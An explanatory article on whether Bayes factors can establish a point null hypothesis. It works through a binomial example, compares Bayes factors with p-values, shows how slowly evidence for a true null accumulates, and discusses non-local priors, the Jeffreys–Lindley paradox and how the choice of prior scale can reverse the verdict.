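# Can a Bayes factor prove a point null hypothesis? Testing one value and summarising the evidence for all of them

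## What a Bayes factor compares

A Bayes factor is a number that measures how much better one hypothesis predicted a set of data than another did. The British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys built a general theory of scientific testing around Bayes factors in *Theory of Probability*, first published in 1939. Psychologists and medical researchers now use them alongside or instead of the older significance tests. Much of their appeal is that they can provide evidence for a hypothesis of no effect, whereas a significance test can only provide evidence against one. Researchers often need such evidence, for example when a theory predicts that nothing will change across a set of conditions, a case given in *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I*, or when a team repeats an earlier study of a useless drug.

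Some researchers treat a large Bayes factor for the null as proof that an effect is exactly zero. Whether it can prove this depends on how it is calculated and on what "proof" means.

### Two hypotheses and their predictions

*Can Bayes Factors "Prove" the Null Hypothesis?* (Smithson, 2019) gives a simple example. A process either succeeds or fails on each trial, and it succeeds in 524 of 985 trials. Is its true success rate exactly one half?

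The unknown quantity under study, called the parameter and written θ (theta), is the true rate. It can differ from the observed proportion, 524/985 or about 0.532, because a process with a true rate of 0.5 will rarely succeed in exactly half its trials. A point null hypothesis gives the parameter one exact value, here θ = 0.5. In other research, the point null is usually an effect of exactly zero, and the same logic applies.

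The rival claim, that θ is not 0.5, is not yet specific enough to test in this way, because it does not fix how probable any particular result would be. To get predictions from it, an analyst must first spread probability over the possible values of θ. This spread is called a prior distribution, or prior. Smithson's alternative has a uniform prior from 0 to 1, so a rate between 0.1 and 0.2 is as plausible in advance as one between 0.5 and 0.6. Statisticians call an alternative "vague" when its prior is spread this widely.

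Now for the predictions. The likelihood of a value of θ is the probability of the observed data if θ had that value. For k successes in n trials it is

C(n, k) × θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of different orders in which k successes can fall among n trials. At θ = 0.5, the likelihood of 524 successes in 985 trials is 0.00339, or about 1 in 295. That looks like bad news for the null, but it isn't. There are 986 possible counts, from 0 to 985, and even the ones that the null makes most probable, 492 and 493, have a probability of only 0.025 each. Jeffreys made the general point: if improbable data were enough to sink a hypothesis, every hypothesis would sink. A likelihood becomes informative only beside another likelihood.

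The alternative has a likelihood for every value of θ, and these differ enormously. A rate of 0.6 gives 524 successes a probability of about 2 in a million, and a rate of 0.8 gives practically none. To get a single figure, we average the likelihoods, weighted by the prior. Schad, Nicenboim and colleagues (2021), in *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors*, call this average the marginal likelihood and stress that it depends on the prior as much as on the data. A uniform prior on θ makes every count from 0 to n equally probable, so the marginal likelihood is 1/(n + 1) whatever the value of k. For 524 successes in 985 trials, it is 1/986, or 0.00101.

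The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two figures. With the null on top, the symbol is BF01, and values above 1 favour the null:

The Bayes factor BF01 is the probability of the data under the null divided by the probability of the data under the alternative. Here it equals (n + 1) × C(n, k) × 0.5^n, which is 0.00339 ÷ 0.00101 ≈ 3.344.

The 524 successes were about 3.3 times as probable under θ = 0.5 as under the vague alternative. Jeffreys derived the same formula for any suggested value of a chance, not only 0.5.

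The null comes out ahead even though the observed rate is 0.532, because the alternative is vague. The alternative assigns the same probability to 3 successes, or to 980, as to the 524 observed. The null concentrates its probability near the middle, and for 985 trials it gives every count from 453 to 532 a higher probability than the alternative does. Schad and colleagues describe this as a built-in Occam's razor, because a hypothesis that could have accommodated almost any outcome gains little support from the one that occurred.

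The Bayes factor can also be read as a contest between two forecasters who state the probability of success before each trial, as *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* does. One always says 1/2. The other starts from the uniform prior and updates after each result. Both say 1/2 before the first trial, so BF01 stays at 1 after it. Jeffreys noticed this and thought it right, since the first trial has to come out one way or the other. If it is a success, the second forecaster raises the probability for the next trial to 2/3. Another success then gives BF01 = (1/2) ÷ (2/3) = 0.75, slightly against the null, and a failure gives (1/2) ÷ (1/3) = 1.5, slightly for it. The product of these ratios over all 985 trials is 3.344, whatever order the successes came in.

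### From the Bayes factor to a probability

A Bayes factor of 3.344 is not a probability that the null is true. To get one, an analyst also needs the probabilities of the hypotheses before the data, their prior probabilities. Dividing one by the other gives the prior odds, and the rule is then

posterior odds = BF01 × prior odds,

where the posterior odds compare the probabilities of the hypotheses after the data. (The word "prior" does double duty here. The prior over values of θ belongs inside the alternative, and it shapes the Bayes factor. The prior odds concern the two hypotheses as wholes, and they do not.) In Bayesian Spectacles' *Bayes Factors for Those Who Hate Bayes Factors*, a blog post, the psychologists Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau trace this equation to a 1921 paper by Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys, and call the Bayes factor a "predictive updating factor".

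With even prior odds, the posterior odds for θ = 0.5 are 3.344 to 1, which is a probability of 3.344/4.344, or about 0.77. With the same Bayes factor, a prior probability of 0.1 for the null would rise to about 0.27, and one of 0.9 would rise to about 0.97.

The calculation includes only two hypotheses, so the 0.77 leaves 0.23 for the vague alternative and nothing for any other hypothesis. Schad and colleagues point out that such a posterior probability is a probability of truth only if the true hypothesis is among those compared. If it is missing, the Bayes factor still measures how well the two hypotheses predicted the data, but only relative to each other.

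### Why a p-value cannot do this job

The standard tool for the same data is the p-value. Wasserstein and Lazar's *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (American Statistical Association, 2016) informally defines it as the probability, under a specified model, of a data summary at least as extreme as the observed one. Under θ = 0.5 the expected count is 492.5, and the observed count of 524 is 31.5 higher. The probability of a count at least that far from 492.5 in either direction is about 0.045 by the usual normal approximation.

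A researcher who follows the common convention that p < 0.05 is "statistically significant" would therefore reject θ = 0.5, even though the data favour θ = 0.5 over the vague alternative by more than three to one. With 985 trials, the same conflict arises for every count from 524 to 532, each of which gives a p-value below 0.05 and a BF01 above 1.

The two numbers don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. The p-value involves no alternative hypothesis. It also includes the probability of outcomes more extreme than the observed one, which led Jeffreys to complain that a true hypothesis might be rejected because it "has not predicted observable results that have not occurred". Wasserstein and Lazar warn that a p-value just under 0.05, taken alone, offers only weak evidence against the null.

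A p-value of 0.9 does not support the null in the way that a p-value of 0.01 counts against it. Suppose the null is a success rate of 0.5. One success in 2 trials and 50 successes in 100 both give a p-value of 1, the highest possible, although the second study provides far more information. BF01 reflects this difference, since it is 1.5 for the smaller study and about 8 for the larger one.

More data do not solve the problem. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of a decade of statistical reform, note that when the null is true, an exact test on continuous data is equally likely to yield any p-value between 0 and 1. A true null therefore does not make p approach 1 as the study grows. Wasserstein and Lazar add that even when p is large, many other hypotheses may fit the data as well as the null does, or better.

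By contrast, a Bayes factor (BF01) well above 1 is evidence that the effect is absent, one well below 1 is evidence that it is present, and one near 1 is an absence of evidence either way (*Replication of null results*, 2024). This is an improvement over the p-value, but Wasserstein and Lazar's worry about other hypotheses still applies, because BF01 = 3.344 compares θ = 0.5 with only one alternative.

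### How large is large?

Jeffreys supplied words for the numbers. His scale, in an appendix to *Theory of Probability*, runs in steps of the square root of ten:

| BF01 | Jeffreys's grade |
|---|---|
| above 1 | null hypothesis supported |
| 1 to 0.32 | evidence against the null, worth no more than a bare mention |
| 0.32 to 0.1 | substantial evidence against the null |
| 0.1 to 0.032 | strong |
| 0.032 to 0.01 | very strong |
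| below 0.01 | decisive |

The scale has several grades for evidence against the null but only one for evidence supporting it, however strong. Later writers applied the same words to the reciprocals, so a BF01 between 3.2 and 10 counts as "substantial" evidence for the null. On that reading, 3.344 only just qualifies.

Verbal labels are an unreliable guide to the strength of a Bayes factor because published scales disagree. *A scale of interpretation for likelihood ratios and Bayes factors* (2022) compares several of them. A ratio of 3.344 is "positive" evidence on the scale of the statisticians Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery and "weak" on Steven Goodman's. Schad and colleagues print a table that makes it "moderate" and credit the table to Jeffreys, whose own appendix doesn't use that word. Richard Royall preferred a physical benchmark, in which balls are drawn with replacement from an urn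 that is either all black or half black. Each black ball doubles the ratio in favour of the all-black urn, so three in a row give a ratio of 8, which Royall called "fairly strong". The 985 trials favour the null by a ratio of 3.344, which is less than the ratio of 4 that two black balls would give.

Jeffreys did not apply the grades strictly either. In a test of an even chance, five successes in five trials give BF01 = 0.19, which is "substantial" evidence against it by the appendix. Yet in the chapter that works out this case, he says that such odds would interest a gambler but deserve hardly more than a passing mention in a scientific paper. He also thought that an error of a factor of 3 in a Bayes factor would seldom change what a researcher did next, and 3.344 is not much more than a factor of 3 from 1, which would be no evidence either way.

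Nobody has shown that equal Bayes factors mean equal strength of evidence in different problems. *How to Measure Evidence and Its Strength* (2023) finds no good argument for Jeffreys's scale and concludes that no universal scale exists. Schad and colleagues similarly criticise the use of thresholds such as 10 to announce a discovery. A Bayes factor measures evidence, but a decision also depends on how bad the possible mistakes would be. The scale's labels are best treated as a convention, useful mainly for quick communication.

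### Four things "proving the null" could mean

The word "prove" in this debate covers at least four claims, and the 985 trials fare differently on each.

Proving a point null could mean establishing it with certainty, as in mathematics. No finite number of trials can do that for an exact rate. The probability of 524 successes in 985 trials is almost the same under θ = 0.5 and θ = 0.5001, so 985 trials could not distinguish the two values. Jeffreys's theory can show at most that it is reasonable to be highly confident in the null.

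Proving the null with high confidence means showing that its posterior probability, given the data, is close to 1. The 0.77 here falls well short. With even prior odds, a posterior probability of 0.95 requires a BF01 of 19, and 0.99 requires 99. A smaller Bayes factor is enough if the null starts with a higher prior probability, but then less of the confidence comes from the data. Either way, the posterior probability is only as reliable as the set of hypotheses used to calculate it.

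A more modest claim is that the data strongly favour the null over a specific alternative. A Bayes factor measures this directly, without prior odds. The claim has to name the alternative, since a different one would give a different Bayes factor from the same 524 successes. The Bayes factor here, 3.344, is not "strong" on any of the scales above.

The last claim, which is easy to confuse with the others, is that any effect is too small to matter. A researcher who makes it must first decide how small is too small. Patra and Jha use the invented case of a school district that tests a reading app and decides beforehand that a gain below 0.2 standard deviations would not justify the cost. They insist that evidence that an effect is exactly zero does not establish that it is negligible in this sense, or vice versa. In the running example, someone might decide that any rate from 0.49 to 0.51 is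 as good as one half. The BF01 of 3.344 does not directly measure the evidence for that claim, because neither of the hypotheses it compares is that the rate lies in that range.

A Bayes factor can give decisive evidence against an exact value even when the difference from that value is negligible in practice. Jeffreys analysed 315,672 throws of dice that the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon had recorded to see whether a five or a six came up exactly one time in three. The observed rate was 0.3377, compared with the expected 0.3333. Jeffreys calculated a BF01 of about 0.0006, or odds of some 1,600 to 1 in favour of a small bias, which is decisive on his scale. He attributed the bias to the pits that mark the spots, which make the five and six faces slightly lighter. But the bias adds only one five or six in about 230 throws, and someone using the dice for board games could accept all these figures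 and still call it negligible.

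## How fast evidence for a true null builds up

Weldon's dice had a small bias, which 315,672 throws revealed. By contrast, when a null hypothesis is exactly true, BF01 rises slowly as trials accumulate. In 985 trials, the strongest possible evidence for a success rate of one half over the uniform alternative comes from 492 or 493 successes, which gives BF01 = 986 × 0.0254, or about 25. With even prior odds, the posterior probability of the null therefore cannot exceed about 0.96. A probability of 0.99 requires a BF01 of 99, which would take about 15,400 evenly split trials.

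### The ceiling

The limit has a simpler form in tests of an average. Suppose n measurements come from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an unknown mean θ and a known variance of 1. The null is θ = 0. The alternative gives θ a normal prior centred on 0 with standard deviation τ, the prior scale. If τ = 1, about two-thirds of the prior probability is on values of θ between −1 and 1.

Under the null, the sample mean follows a normal distribution around 0 with variance 1/n, which is pure sampling error. Under the alternative, the true effect also varies, so the variance is τ² + 1/n. Dividing the first density by the second gives

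BF01 = √(1 + nτ²) × exp(−(z²/2) × nτ²/(1 + nτ²)),

where z is the sample mean in standard errors, that is, the sample mean multiplied by √n. Pawel and Held (2024), in *Closed-Form Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors*, trace the idea to a 1936 paper by Jeffreys. They point out that it also works, approximately, for many other estimates that come with a standard error, such as differences between groups.

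The exponential part of the formula equals 1 when z = 0 and is smaller for any other z, so BF01 is at most √(1 + nτ²). It reaches this maximum only when the sample mean is exactly zero. The maximum is the spread of sample means predicted by the alternative divided by the spread predicted by the null. As n increases, the null's spread shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the alternative's never falls below τ, so the maximum grows like √n. It also grows with τ, so the prior scale is a common source of disagreement.

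With τ = 1, a BF01 of 10 requires at least 99 observations, because 1 + n must be at least 100. A BF01 of 100 requires at least 9,999 observations and a BF01 of 1,000 at least 999,999, so each tenfold increase in the Bayes factor takes about a hundred times as much data.

Those are minimum sample sizes. Real samples give weaker evidence because the sample mean is almost never exactly zero, even when the true effect is. With 100 observations and a true null, half of all studies give a BF01 below 8.0, and one in twenty gives a BF01 below 1.5. About 3% give a BF01 below 1, which favours the alternative. For a 95% chance of a BF01 of at least 10, a researcher needs about 4,650 observations.

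### Why a false null loses so much faster

The table shows BF01 for τ = 1 when the sample mean happens to equal the true effect.

| Observations | True effect 0 | True effect 0.1 | True effect 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 6.1 | 0.00004 |
| 400 | 20.0 | 2.7 | 4 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 1,600 | 40.0 | 0.013 | 6 × 10⁻⁸⁶ |

For the row with 100 observations, if the true effect is 0.5, or half a standard deviation, z is typically 5 and BF01 is about 0.00004, which is odds of more than 20,000 to 1 against the null. About one study in six has a z below 4, which gives odds against the null of 270 to 1 or less. But 100 observations could never give odds of much more than 10 to 1 in favour of a true null.

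Evidence for a true null grows like √n, while evidence against a false null grows exponentially with n. This is because one forecaster always makes the null's forecast and the other learns from the data. When the null is true, the learner's forecasts move towards the null's, so each new observation does less to separate them. The hundredth observation raises the ceiling on the Bayes factor for the null from 10 to 10.05, a gain of half a percent. When the true effect is 0.5, the first forecaster keeps predicting zero. Each observation then cuts the probability of the data under the null, relative to their probability under the true effect, by about 12% on average, and these reductions compound, which makes the growth exponential.

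Johnson and Rossell (2010), in *On the use of non-local prior densities in Bayesian hypothesis tests*, treat this imbalance as a defect of most Bayesian tests and conclude that strong evidence for a true null is often out of reach even in moderately large samples. Johnson (2013), in *Uniformly Most Powerful Bayesian Tests*, goes further and calls many such tests only marginally better than significance tests at summarising evidence for the null. That criticism is fair when the aim is a BF01 of 30 or 100, but it seems too harsh for modest levels of evidence. With τ = 1 and 100 observations, a true null has about an 88% chance of producing a BF01 above 3, and no p-value can provide comparable evidence for the null.

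In the column for an effect of 0.1, the null is false, yet the evidence for it rises at first, peaks at about 100 observations, and falls back to 1 only at about 650. The peak generally comes at about 1/θ² observations, so the evidence is misleading for longer when the effect is smaller. Pawel and Held (2026), in *Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs*, plot a simulated run with a real effect. BF01 passes 3 after about 20 observations, so a researcher who had planned to stop at 3 would have announced support for the null. After about 50 observations, BF01 drops quickly below 1/3 and then below 1/10.

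Pawel and Held note that when the null is true, the probability of ever seeing misleading evidence against it is bounded, however often the researcher looks at the data. For example, the probability that BF01 ever falls to 1/10 is at most 1 in 10. When the null is false, the probability of ever seeing misleading evidence for it has a matching bound only on average over the effects in the alternative's prior. For a particular small effect, that probability can be much higher.

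### What consistency promises

Defenders of Bayes factors can reply that, with enough data, the Bayes factor will favour the true hypothesis, a property called consistency. *Bayes Factor Consistency* (Chib and Kuffner, 2016) defines a Bayes factor as consistent if, as the sample grows without limit, BF01 tends to infinity when the null is true and to zero when the alternative is true. The normal-mean formula meets both conditions. When the null is true, z keeps fluctuating within the same range while the ceiling on BF01 rises. When the null is false, z² grows in proportion to n, so the exponential factor shrinks faster than the square root grows.

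Consistency is an advantage of Bayes factors over p-values, which lack it, but it only describes what happens in the limit. The posterior probability of a true null approaches 1 as the sample grows but never reaches it. With even prior odds and τ = 1, it is at most 0.909 after 99 observations, 0.990 after 9,999 and 0.999 after 999,999.

Consistency also does not give a sample size that is large enough for every effect. Chib and Kuffner note that the convergence is pointwise and not uniform, which means that the Bayes factor eventually favours the true hypothesis for each fixed effect, but the number of observations needed can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the true effect is 0.01 and the sample mean equals it. After 10,000 observations, BF01 is about 61 in favour of the false null, and it does not fall below 1 until about 117,000 observations. A researcher with 10,000 observations cannot tell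 from a BF01 of 61 whether the effect is zero or 0.01.

The definition also assumes that one of the two hypotheses contains the truth. Chib and Kuffner explain that if neither does, researchers can at best hope that the Bayes factor will come to favour the one closer to the truth. This matters for anyone who doubts that effects are ever exactly zero.

Consistency also has to be proved for each type of test. *Consistency of Bayes factors for linear models* (2025) proves that several Bayes factors for comparing regression models, which predict an outcome from several variables, are inconsistent even when the null model is true. When the number of variables grows in proportion to the sample, every Bayes factor it examines is inconsistent for some true alternatives.

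### Alternatives that keep away from zero

Evidence for a true null builds up slowly because the alternative includes effects close to zero. A normal prior centred on zero has its highest density at zero, the value the alternative is supposed to rule out. When the null is true, the alternative's average likelihood comes almost entirely from effects within a few standard errors of zero, which predict the data about as well as the null does. The width of that range and the share of the prior inside it both shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so the Bayes factor in favour of the null grows in proportion to √n.

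Evidence for a true null can grow exponentially if the alternative has no probability near the null value, as when it names one distant value. Johnson gives the example of a clinical trial in which the standard treatment works for 25% of patients, and 7 of 30 patients respond to a new version of it. For the null hypothesis that the new version also has a 25% response rate, BF01 is 6.3 against a rate of exactly 40% and 5.2 against a uniform alternative. If 70 of 300 patients responded instead, the same proportion, BF01 would be about 100 million against the 40% rate but 13 against the uniform alternative. However, a Bayes factor of 100 million against a rate of 40% provides very little evidence about a rate of 27%.

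Johnson and Rossell proposed a compromise, the non-local prior. It spreads probability over many effects, as a vague alternative does, but its density falls to zero at the null value. Their moment prior multiplies a normal density by θ²/τ², which produces two humps with peaks at ±τ√2 and a dip to zero between them. Pawel and Held's 2024 article gives the Bayes factor:

BF01 = (1 + nτ²)^(3/2) × exp(−w/2) ÷ (1 + w), where w = z² × nτ²/(1 + nτ²).

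The ceiling on BF01 is now (1 + nτ²)^(3/2). It grows like n^(3/2) because the strip around zero still narrows like 1/√n, while the prior density inside it now shrinks like 1/n. With prior peaks at ±0.5, BF01 can reach 10 at 30 observations and 100 at 165, compared with 99 and 9,999 observations for the normal prior with τ = 1. Evidence against a false null still grows exponentially with n. If the true effect is 0.5, 100 observations typically give odds of about 50,000 to 1 against the null.

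Other priors raise the rate further. Datta, Shudde and Johnson (2023), in *Bayes Factors Based on Test Statistics and Non-Local Moment Prior Densities*, replace θ² with higher powers. Each increase of two in the power raises the exponent of n by one and narrows the prior's humps. In the limit, the prior is concentrated entirely at the hypothesised effect. Datta, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *On Bayes factor functions*, prove that inverse-moment priors, whose density vanishes even faster as θ approaches zero, give evidence for a true null that grows exponentially in √n.

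They also warn that such rates can mislead in finite samples, so they calculated the average posterior probability that each prior gives to the true hypothesis. Non-local priors gave it a clearly higher probability when the prior was wide compared with the standard error, as it would be with 100 observations and expected effects of about 0.5. With narrower priors, no type of prior gave convincing evidence on average.

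A non-local prior gains this extra speed by assuming that real effects are unlikely to be very small, so it can do worse when the true effect is small. The moment prior with peaks at ±0.5 gives a real effect less than a 1% chance of lying between −0.1 and 0.1, while the normal prior with τ = 1 gives it about 8%. If the true effect is 0.1 and the sample mean equals it, 100 observations give a BF01 of 16 for the false null with the moment prior and 6.1 with the normal prior. With 400 observations, the values are 10 and 2.7. *Testing Un-Separated Hypotheses by Estimating a Distance* (2013) reports the same weakness in simulations, where the non-local prior seemed to penalise the alternative too heavily and chose the null even when the parameter was a reasonable distance from it.

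Whether to use an alternative that excludes tiny effects depends on what the researcher knows. If a theory predicts effects of about half a standard deviation, such an alternative represents the theory better than a bell curve centred on zero. If nobody knows how large the effect might be, much of the extra evidence for the null comes from the assumption that small effects don't occur. One response is to report how the Bayes factor changes with the hypothesised effect size, as Datta and two sets of co-authors do with Bayes factor functions.

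### How many observations a test needs

Pawel and Held's 2024 article gives formulas for planning Bayes factor studies, which researchers used to do by simulating thousands of data sets. One of its examples shows how many more people a study needs when the null is true. Two groups differ by an unknown number of standard deviations, and the alternative hypothesis gives that difference a normal prior with variance 1/2. The researcher wants a 95% chance of reaching odds of 6 to 1 in favour of whichever hypothesis is true. If the true difference is 0.5, the study needs 153 people per group. If it is zero, the study needs 6,691 per group, about 44 times as many.

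The ceiling explains the gap. With two groups of 153 people it is √(1 + 153/4), or about 6.3, so a BF01 of 6 requires an observed difference of almost exactly zero. Pawel and Held put the chance of that at about 20% when the null is true. A moment prior with peaks at ±0.5 brings the requirement for a true null down to about 500 per group and leaves the requirement for a true difference of 0.5 at about 150. (The article prints 997 and 302 as the sizes of each group, but its own formula yields those numbers only as totals for both groups.)

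Wong and Tendeiro (2025), in *On a generalizable approach for sample size determination in Bayesian t tests*, extend the method to t tests, which don't assume that the variance is known. Their example uses one group, a threshold of 10 and a Cauchy prior, which has heavier tails than a normal prior and is the default for many psychologists. If real effects follow that prior, 186 participants give an 80% chance of odds of at least 10 to 1 against a false null. If the null is true, the same sample size gives only a 47% chance of equally strong evidence for it. So when there is no effect, a study with conventional power to find one has about an even chance of ending without strong evidence. Wong and Tendeiro also found that non-local priors raise the risk of misleading evidence against a true null when the groups are very small. At a threshold of 3, that risk can exceed 5%.

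In medicine, the ceiling affects when a trial can stop. *Bayesian designs of phase II oncology trials to select maximum effective dose* says that designs with ordinary alternatives cannot end early in favour of a true null, so it recommends non-local priors. In Johnson's trial of 30 patients, with a uniform alternative, the result most favourable to the null is 7 responses, which gives a BF01 of 5.2. A rule that stopped the trial for futility at a BF01 of 10 could not take effect until the trial had enrolled more than 110 patients, even if the drug had no effect.

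## How the choice of alternative decides the verdict

BF01 compares the null with one specific alternative, so the same data can favour the null over one alternative but favour another alternative over the null. In the running example, the alternative has been a uniform prior on success rates from 0 to 1. In the table, the null stays at θ = 0.5 and the data at 524 successes in 985 trials. Only the range of the alternative's uniform prior changes.

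| Range of rates under the alternative | BF01 |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 3.34 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 1.67 |
| 0.35 to 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.84 |

The null beats the vaguest alternative, a uniform prior on rates from 0 to 1, by 3.3 to 1, but loses by about 2.6 to 1 to an alternative that allows only rates from 0.45 to 0.55. After 985 trials, only rates between about 0.48 and 0.58 fit the data at all well. The uniform prior on 0 to 1 puts about nine-tenths of its probability outside that range, which lowers its average likelihood. Restricting the prior to 0.45 to 0.55 makes it ten times as dense there and raises the average likelihood from 0.00101 to 0.00885. The null's likelihood, 0.00339, lies between the two. Narrowing the range further, to 0.49 to 0.51, stops helping because it leaves out the rates near 0.53 that fit best, and the remaining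 rates predict almost the same data as the null does.

The Bayes factors 3.34 and 0.38 are both correct. They differ because the first compares an even chance with "any rate at all" and the second with "a rate within five points of one half".

### The same p-value in a larger sample

The running example has a p-value of 0.045 and a Bayes factor that favours the null. This is a mild case of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, named after Jeffreys and the British statistician Dennis Lindley. Lindley (1957), in *A Statistical Paradox*, imagined samples of different sizes whose means all lie exactly 1.96 standard errors from the null value, so that each is just significant at the 5% level. He gave the null a prior probability of one half and spread the rest evenly over an interval. With 10 observations the posterior probability of the null is 0.156. With 300 it is 0.503, so a significant result has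 left opinion where it started. With 10,000 it is 0.854, and with 100,000 it is 0.949. (Lindley's text puts the sharpest conflict at about 10,000 observations, but his table puts it at about 100,000.)

A normal prior reaches the same point sooner. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, takes z = 1.96 and 16,818 observations, with a prior scale τ of 1. The normal-mean formula from the previous section then gives

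BF01 = √16,819 × exp(−1.92) ≈ 129.7 × 0.1465 ≈ 19.

With even prior odds, the null has a posterior probability of 0.95, although a 95% confidence interval excludes it.

Both calculations are right. The sample mean is only 0.015 standard deviations from zero, and the confidence interval runs from just above 0 to 0.03. A deviation of about two standard errors is somewhat surprising if the effect is zero. But a mean this small is far more surprising if the alternative is true, because the alternative puts only about 2.4% of its probability on effects within 0.03 of zero. The p-value measures only how surprising the result is if the effect is zero.

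Lindley concluded that significance at 5% means different things in small and large samples. Jeffreys had been making the point since 1935. Wagenmakers and Ly (2021), in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, trace it through 16 articles and two books, in which he insisted that no fixed multiple of the standard error could measure evidence. They also show that the conflict arises even without an exact null, whenever the sceptic's prior is more concentrated around zero than the proponent's. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) compares the result to the twin paradox in relativity, which looks like a contradiction until someone explains it.

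Robert points out that z does not stay at 1.96 as a single study grows, whichever hypothesis is true. The paradox therefore concerns different studies that happen to share a p-value. It should worry readers who treat p = 0.05 as equally strong evidence whether it comes from 50 people or 50,000.

### Why an infinitely vague alternative always loses

In the normal-mean formula, the sample size and the prior scale appear only as the product nτ². For a fixed z, making the prior ten times as wide therefore has the same effect on BF01 as collecting a hundred times as much data. Lovric (2025), in *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is*, nevertheless wants separate names for the two effects, because a researcher collects the data but chooses the prior. He reserves Lindley's name for the effect of a growing sample and calls the effect of a widening prior "Bartlett's anomaly".

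The statistician M. S. Bartlett noticed in 1957 that Lindley had left the width of the interval out of his formula, and that the odds for the null are proportional to that width. Lindley's 300 observations give even odds when the interval is one standard deviation wide, and about 10 to 1 for the null when it is ten. An infinite width gives what Bartlett called "the silly answer", that the null is certain whatever the data.

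The usual penalty for a vague prior reaches its limit when the prior leaves no probability for the values that the data make plausible. If 100 observations give z = 5, the p-value is below one in a million. With a prior standard deviation of τ = 1, the odds are more than 23,000 to 1 against the null, but with τ = 27,000 they slightly favour it.

A completely flat prior over all numbers is even less reasonable than proposing an effect of 27,000 standard deviations, but analysts sometimes use one to appear neutral. Robert argues that someone who can say nothing about the effect under the alternative should not choose that alternative. A success rate must lie between 0 and 1, so even the widest uniform prior in the running example gives a Bayes factor of only 3.34, but a mean has no natural limits to restrict how wide the prior can be.

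The same dependence appears on a smaller scale in ordinary research. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, compares several versions of the conversation with a baseline version. For a version restricted to facts, BF01 was 4.56 with a prior standard deviation of 10, 9.11 with 20 and 17.70 with 40. It doubled each time because the prior was already much wider than the standard error. The same data therefore gave "substantial" evidence for no difference under the narrowest of these priors and "strong" evidence under the widest, in Jeffreys's terms. The direction of the evidence held throughout. Among the comparisons that favoured the null, the lowest BF01 was 2.11, and a version without facts did worse than the baseline, with odds between 9.3 and 38.5 to 1 against the null.

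### The flip point

The choice of prior scale can reverse which hypothesis the Bayes factor favours. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, proves that for a normal mean with known variance, and any result more than one standard error from zero, this reversal happens at exactly one prior scale, which he calls the flip point.

The proof follows BF01 as τ grows from zero. At τ = 0 the alternative is identical to the null, so BF01 is 1. Write k for nτ². The slope of the logarithm of BF01 then has the same sign as 1 + k − z². If |z| is above 1, the slope starts out negative, reaches zero at k = z² − 1 and is positive from there on. BF01 therefore dips below 1, bottoms out, and climbs without limit, crossing 1 once on the way up. The crossing point k* satisfies

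(1 + k*) × ln(1 + k*) = z² × k*.

If |z| is 1 or less, there is no dip, and the null wins at every scale.

Lovric's main example has z = 2 and 50 observations, which gives p = 0.046 and a flip point at τ = 0.99. An analyst with τ = 0.8 gets BF01 = 0.83 and leans towards an effect, while a colleague with τ = 1.5 gets 1.47 and leans towards zero. The verdict also depends on the scale of the Cauchy priors that psychologists use by default. The standard scale of 0.707 gives a Bayes factor of almost exactly 1 for these data.

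Lovric presents this as a conflict within Bayesian inference, in which two analysts reach opposite conclusions from one data set. The example is a weaker argument against Bayes factors than it sounds, because 0.83 and 1.47 are both close to 1, and both analysts should report that the data hardly distinguish the hypotheses. They disagree only if they treat 1 as a cutoff. No value of τ makes z = 2 strong evidence against the null, since the lowest possible BF01 is 0.45, or about 2.2 to 1 against the null. When the data are clearer, the verdict flips only at an unrealistically large τ. With z = 3 and 50 observations, it flips at τ = 12.7, a scale on which effects of a dozen standard deviations are routine.

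His other example is harder to dismiss. A trial with 5,000 observations yields z = 1.96, an observed effect of 0.028 standard deviations. The flip point is now at τ = 0.09. Lovric's four priors give these results:

| Prior scale τ | BF01 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.62 |
| 0.707 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 20.7 |

That is a 33-fold range, and most of it lies well away from 1. No τ gives odds of more than about 2.1 to 1 against the null, so the danger in a large study with a borderline result is that a conventional prior will produce impressive-looking evidence for exactly zero. Lovric describes the analyst with τ = 0.05 as unusually sceptical, which seems backwards for a trial of this size. The trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.04, and whoever paid for 5,000 observations presumably thought effects that small were possible. For them the relevant number is 0.62, because 20.7 comes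 from comparing the null with effects they never expected.

### Simonsohn's objections

The behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn makes a blunter case against default alternatives in *The Default Bayesian Test is Prejudiced Against Small Effects* (Simonsohn, 2015), a post on the blog Data Colada. He is concerned with the many researchers who leave their software's settings unchanged, and so use an alternative centred on zero with a scale of about 0.7 standard deviations. He says this comes close to asking whether the effect is zero or "biggish", so a small effect gets taken for zero.

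He supports this with a simulation in which every study has a 50% chance of a significant result, so smaller effects come with larger samples. The default test wrongly supported the null, by 3 to 1 or more, in about 5% of studies when the true effect was 0.64, and about five times as often when it was 0.28. This is another instance of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, because z averages about 1.96 at 50% power, and at a fixed z a larger sample shifts the Bayes factor towards the null.

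Simonsohn's real example is an experiment on Facebook in which people who saw pictures of friends who had voted became 0.39% more likely to vote. The p-value was .02 and the whole confidence interval lay above zero, but the default Bayes factor was 35 to 1 in favour of no effect. He objects to the usual report that "the data support the null". He wants researchers to add that they compared the null with "one mathematically elegant alternative hypothesis", which does not interest him.

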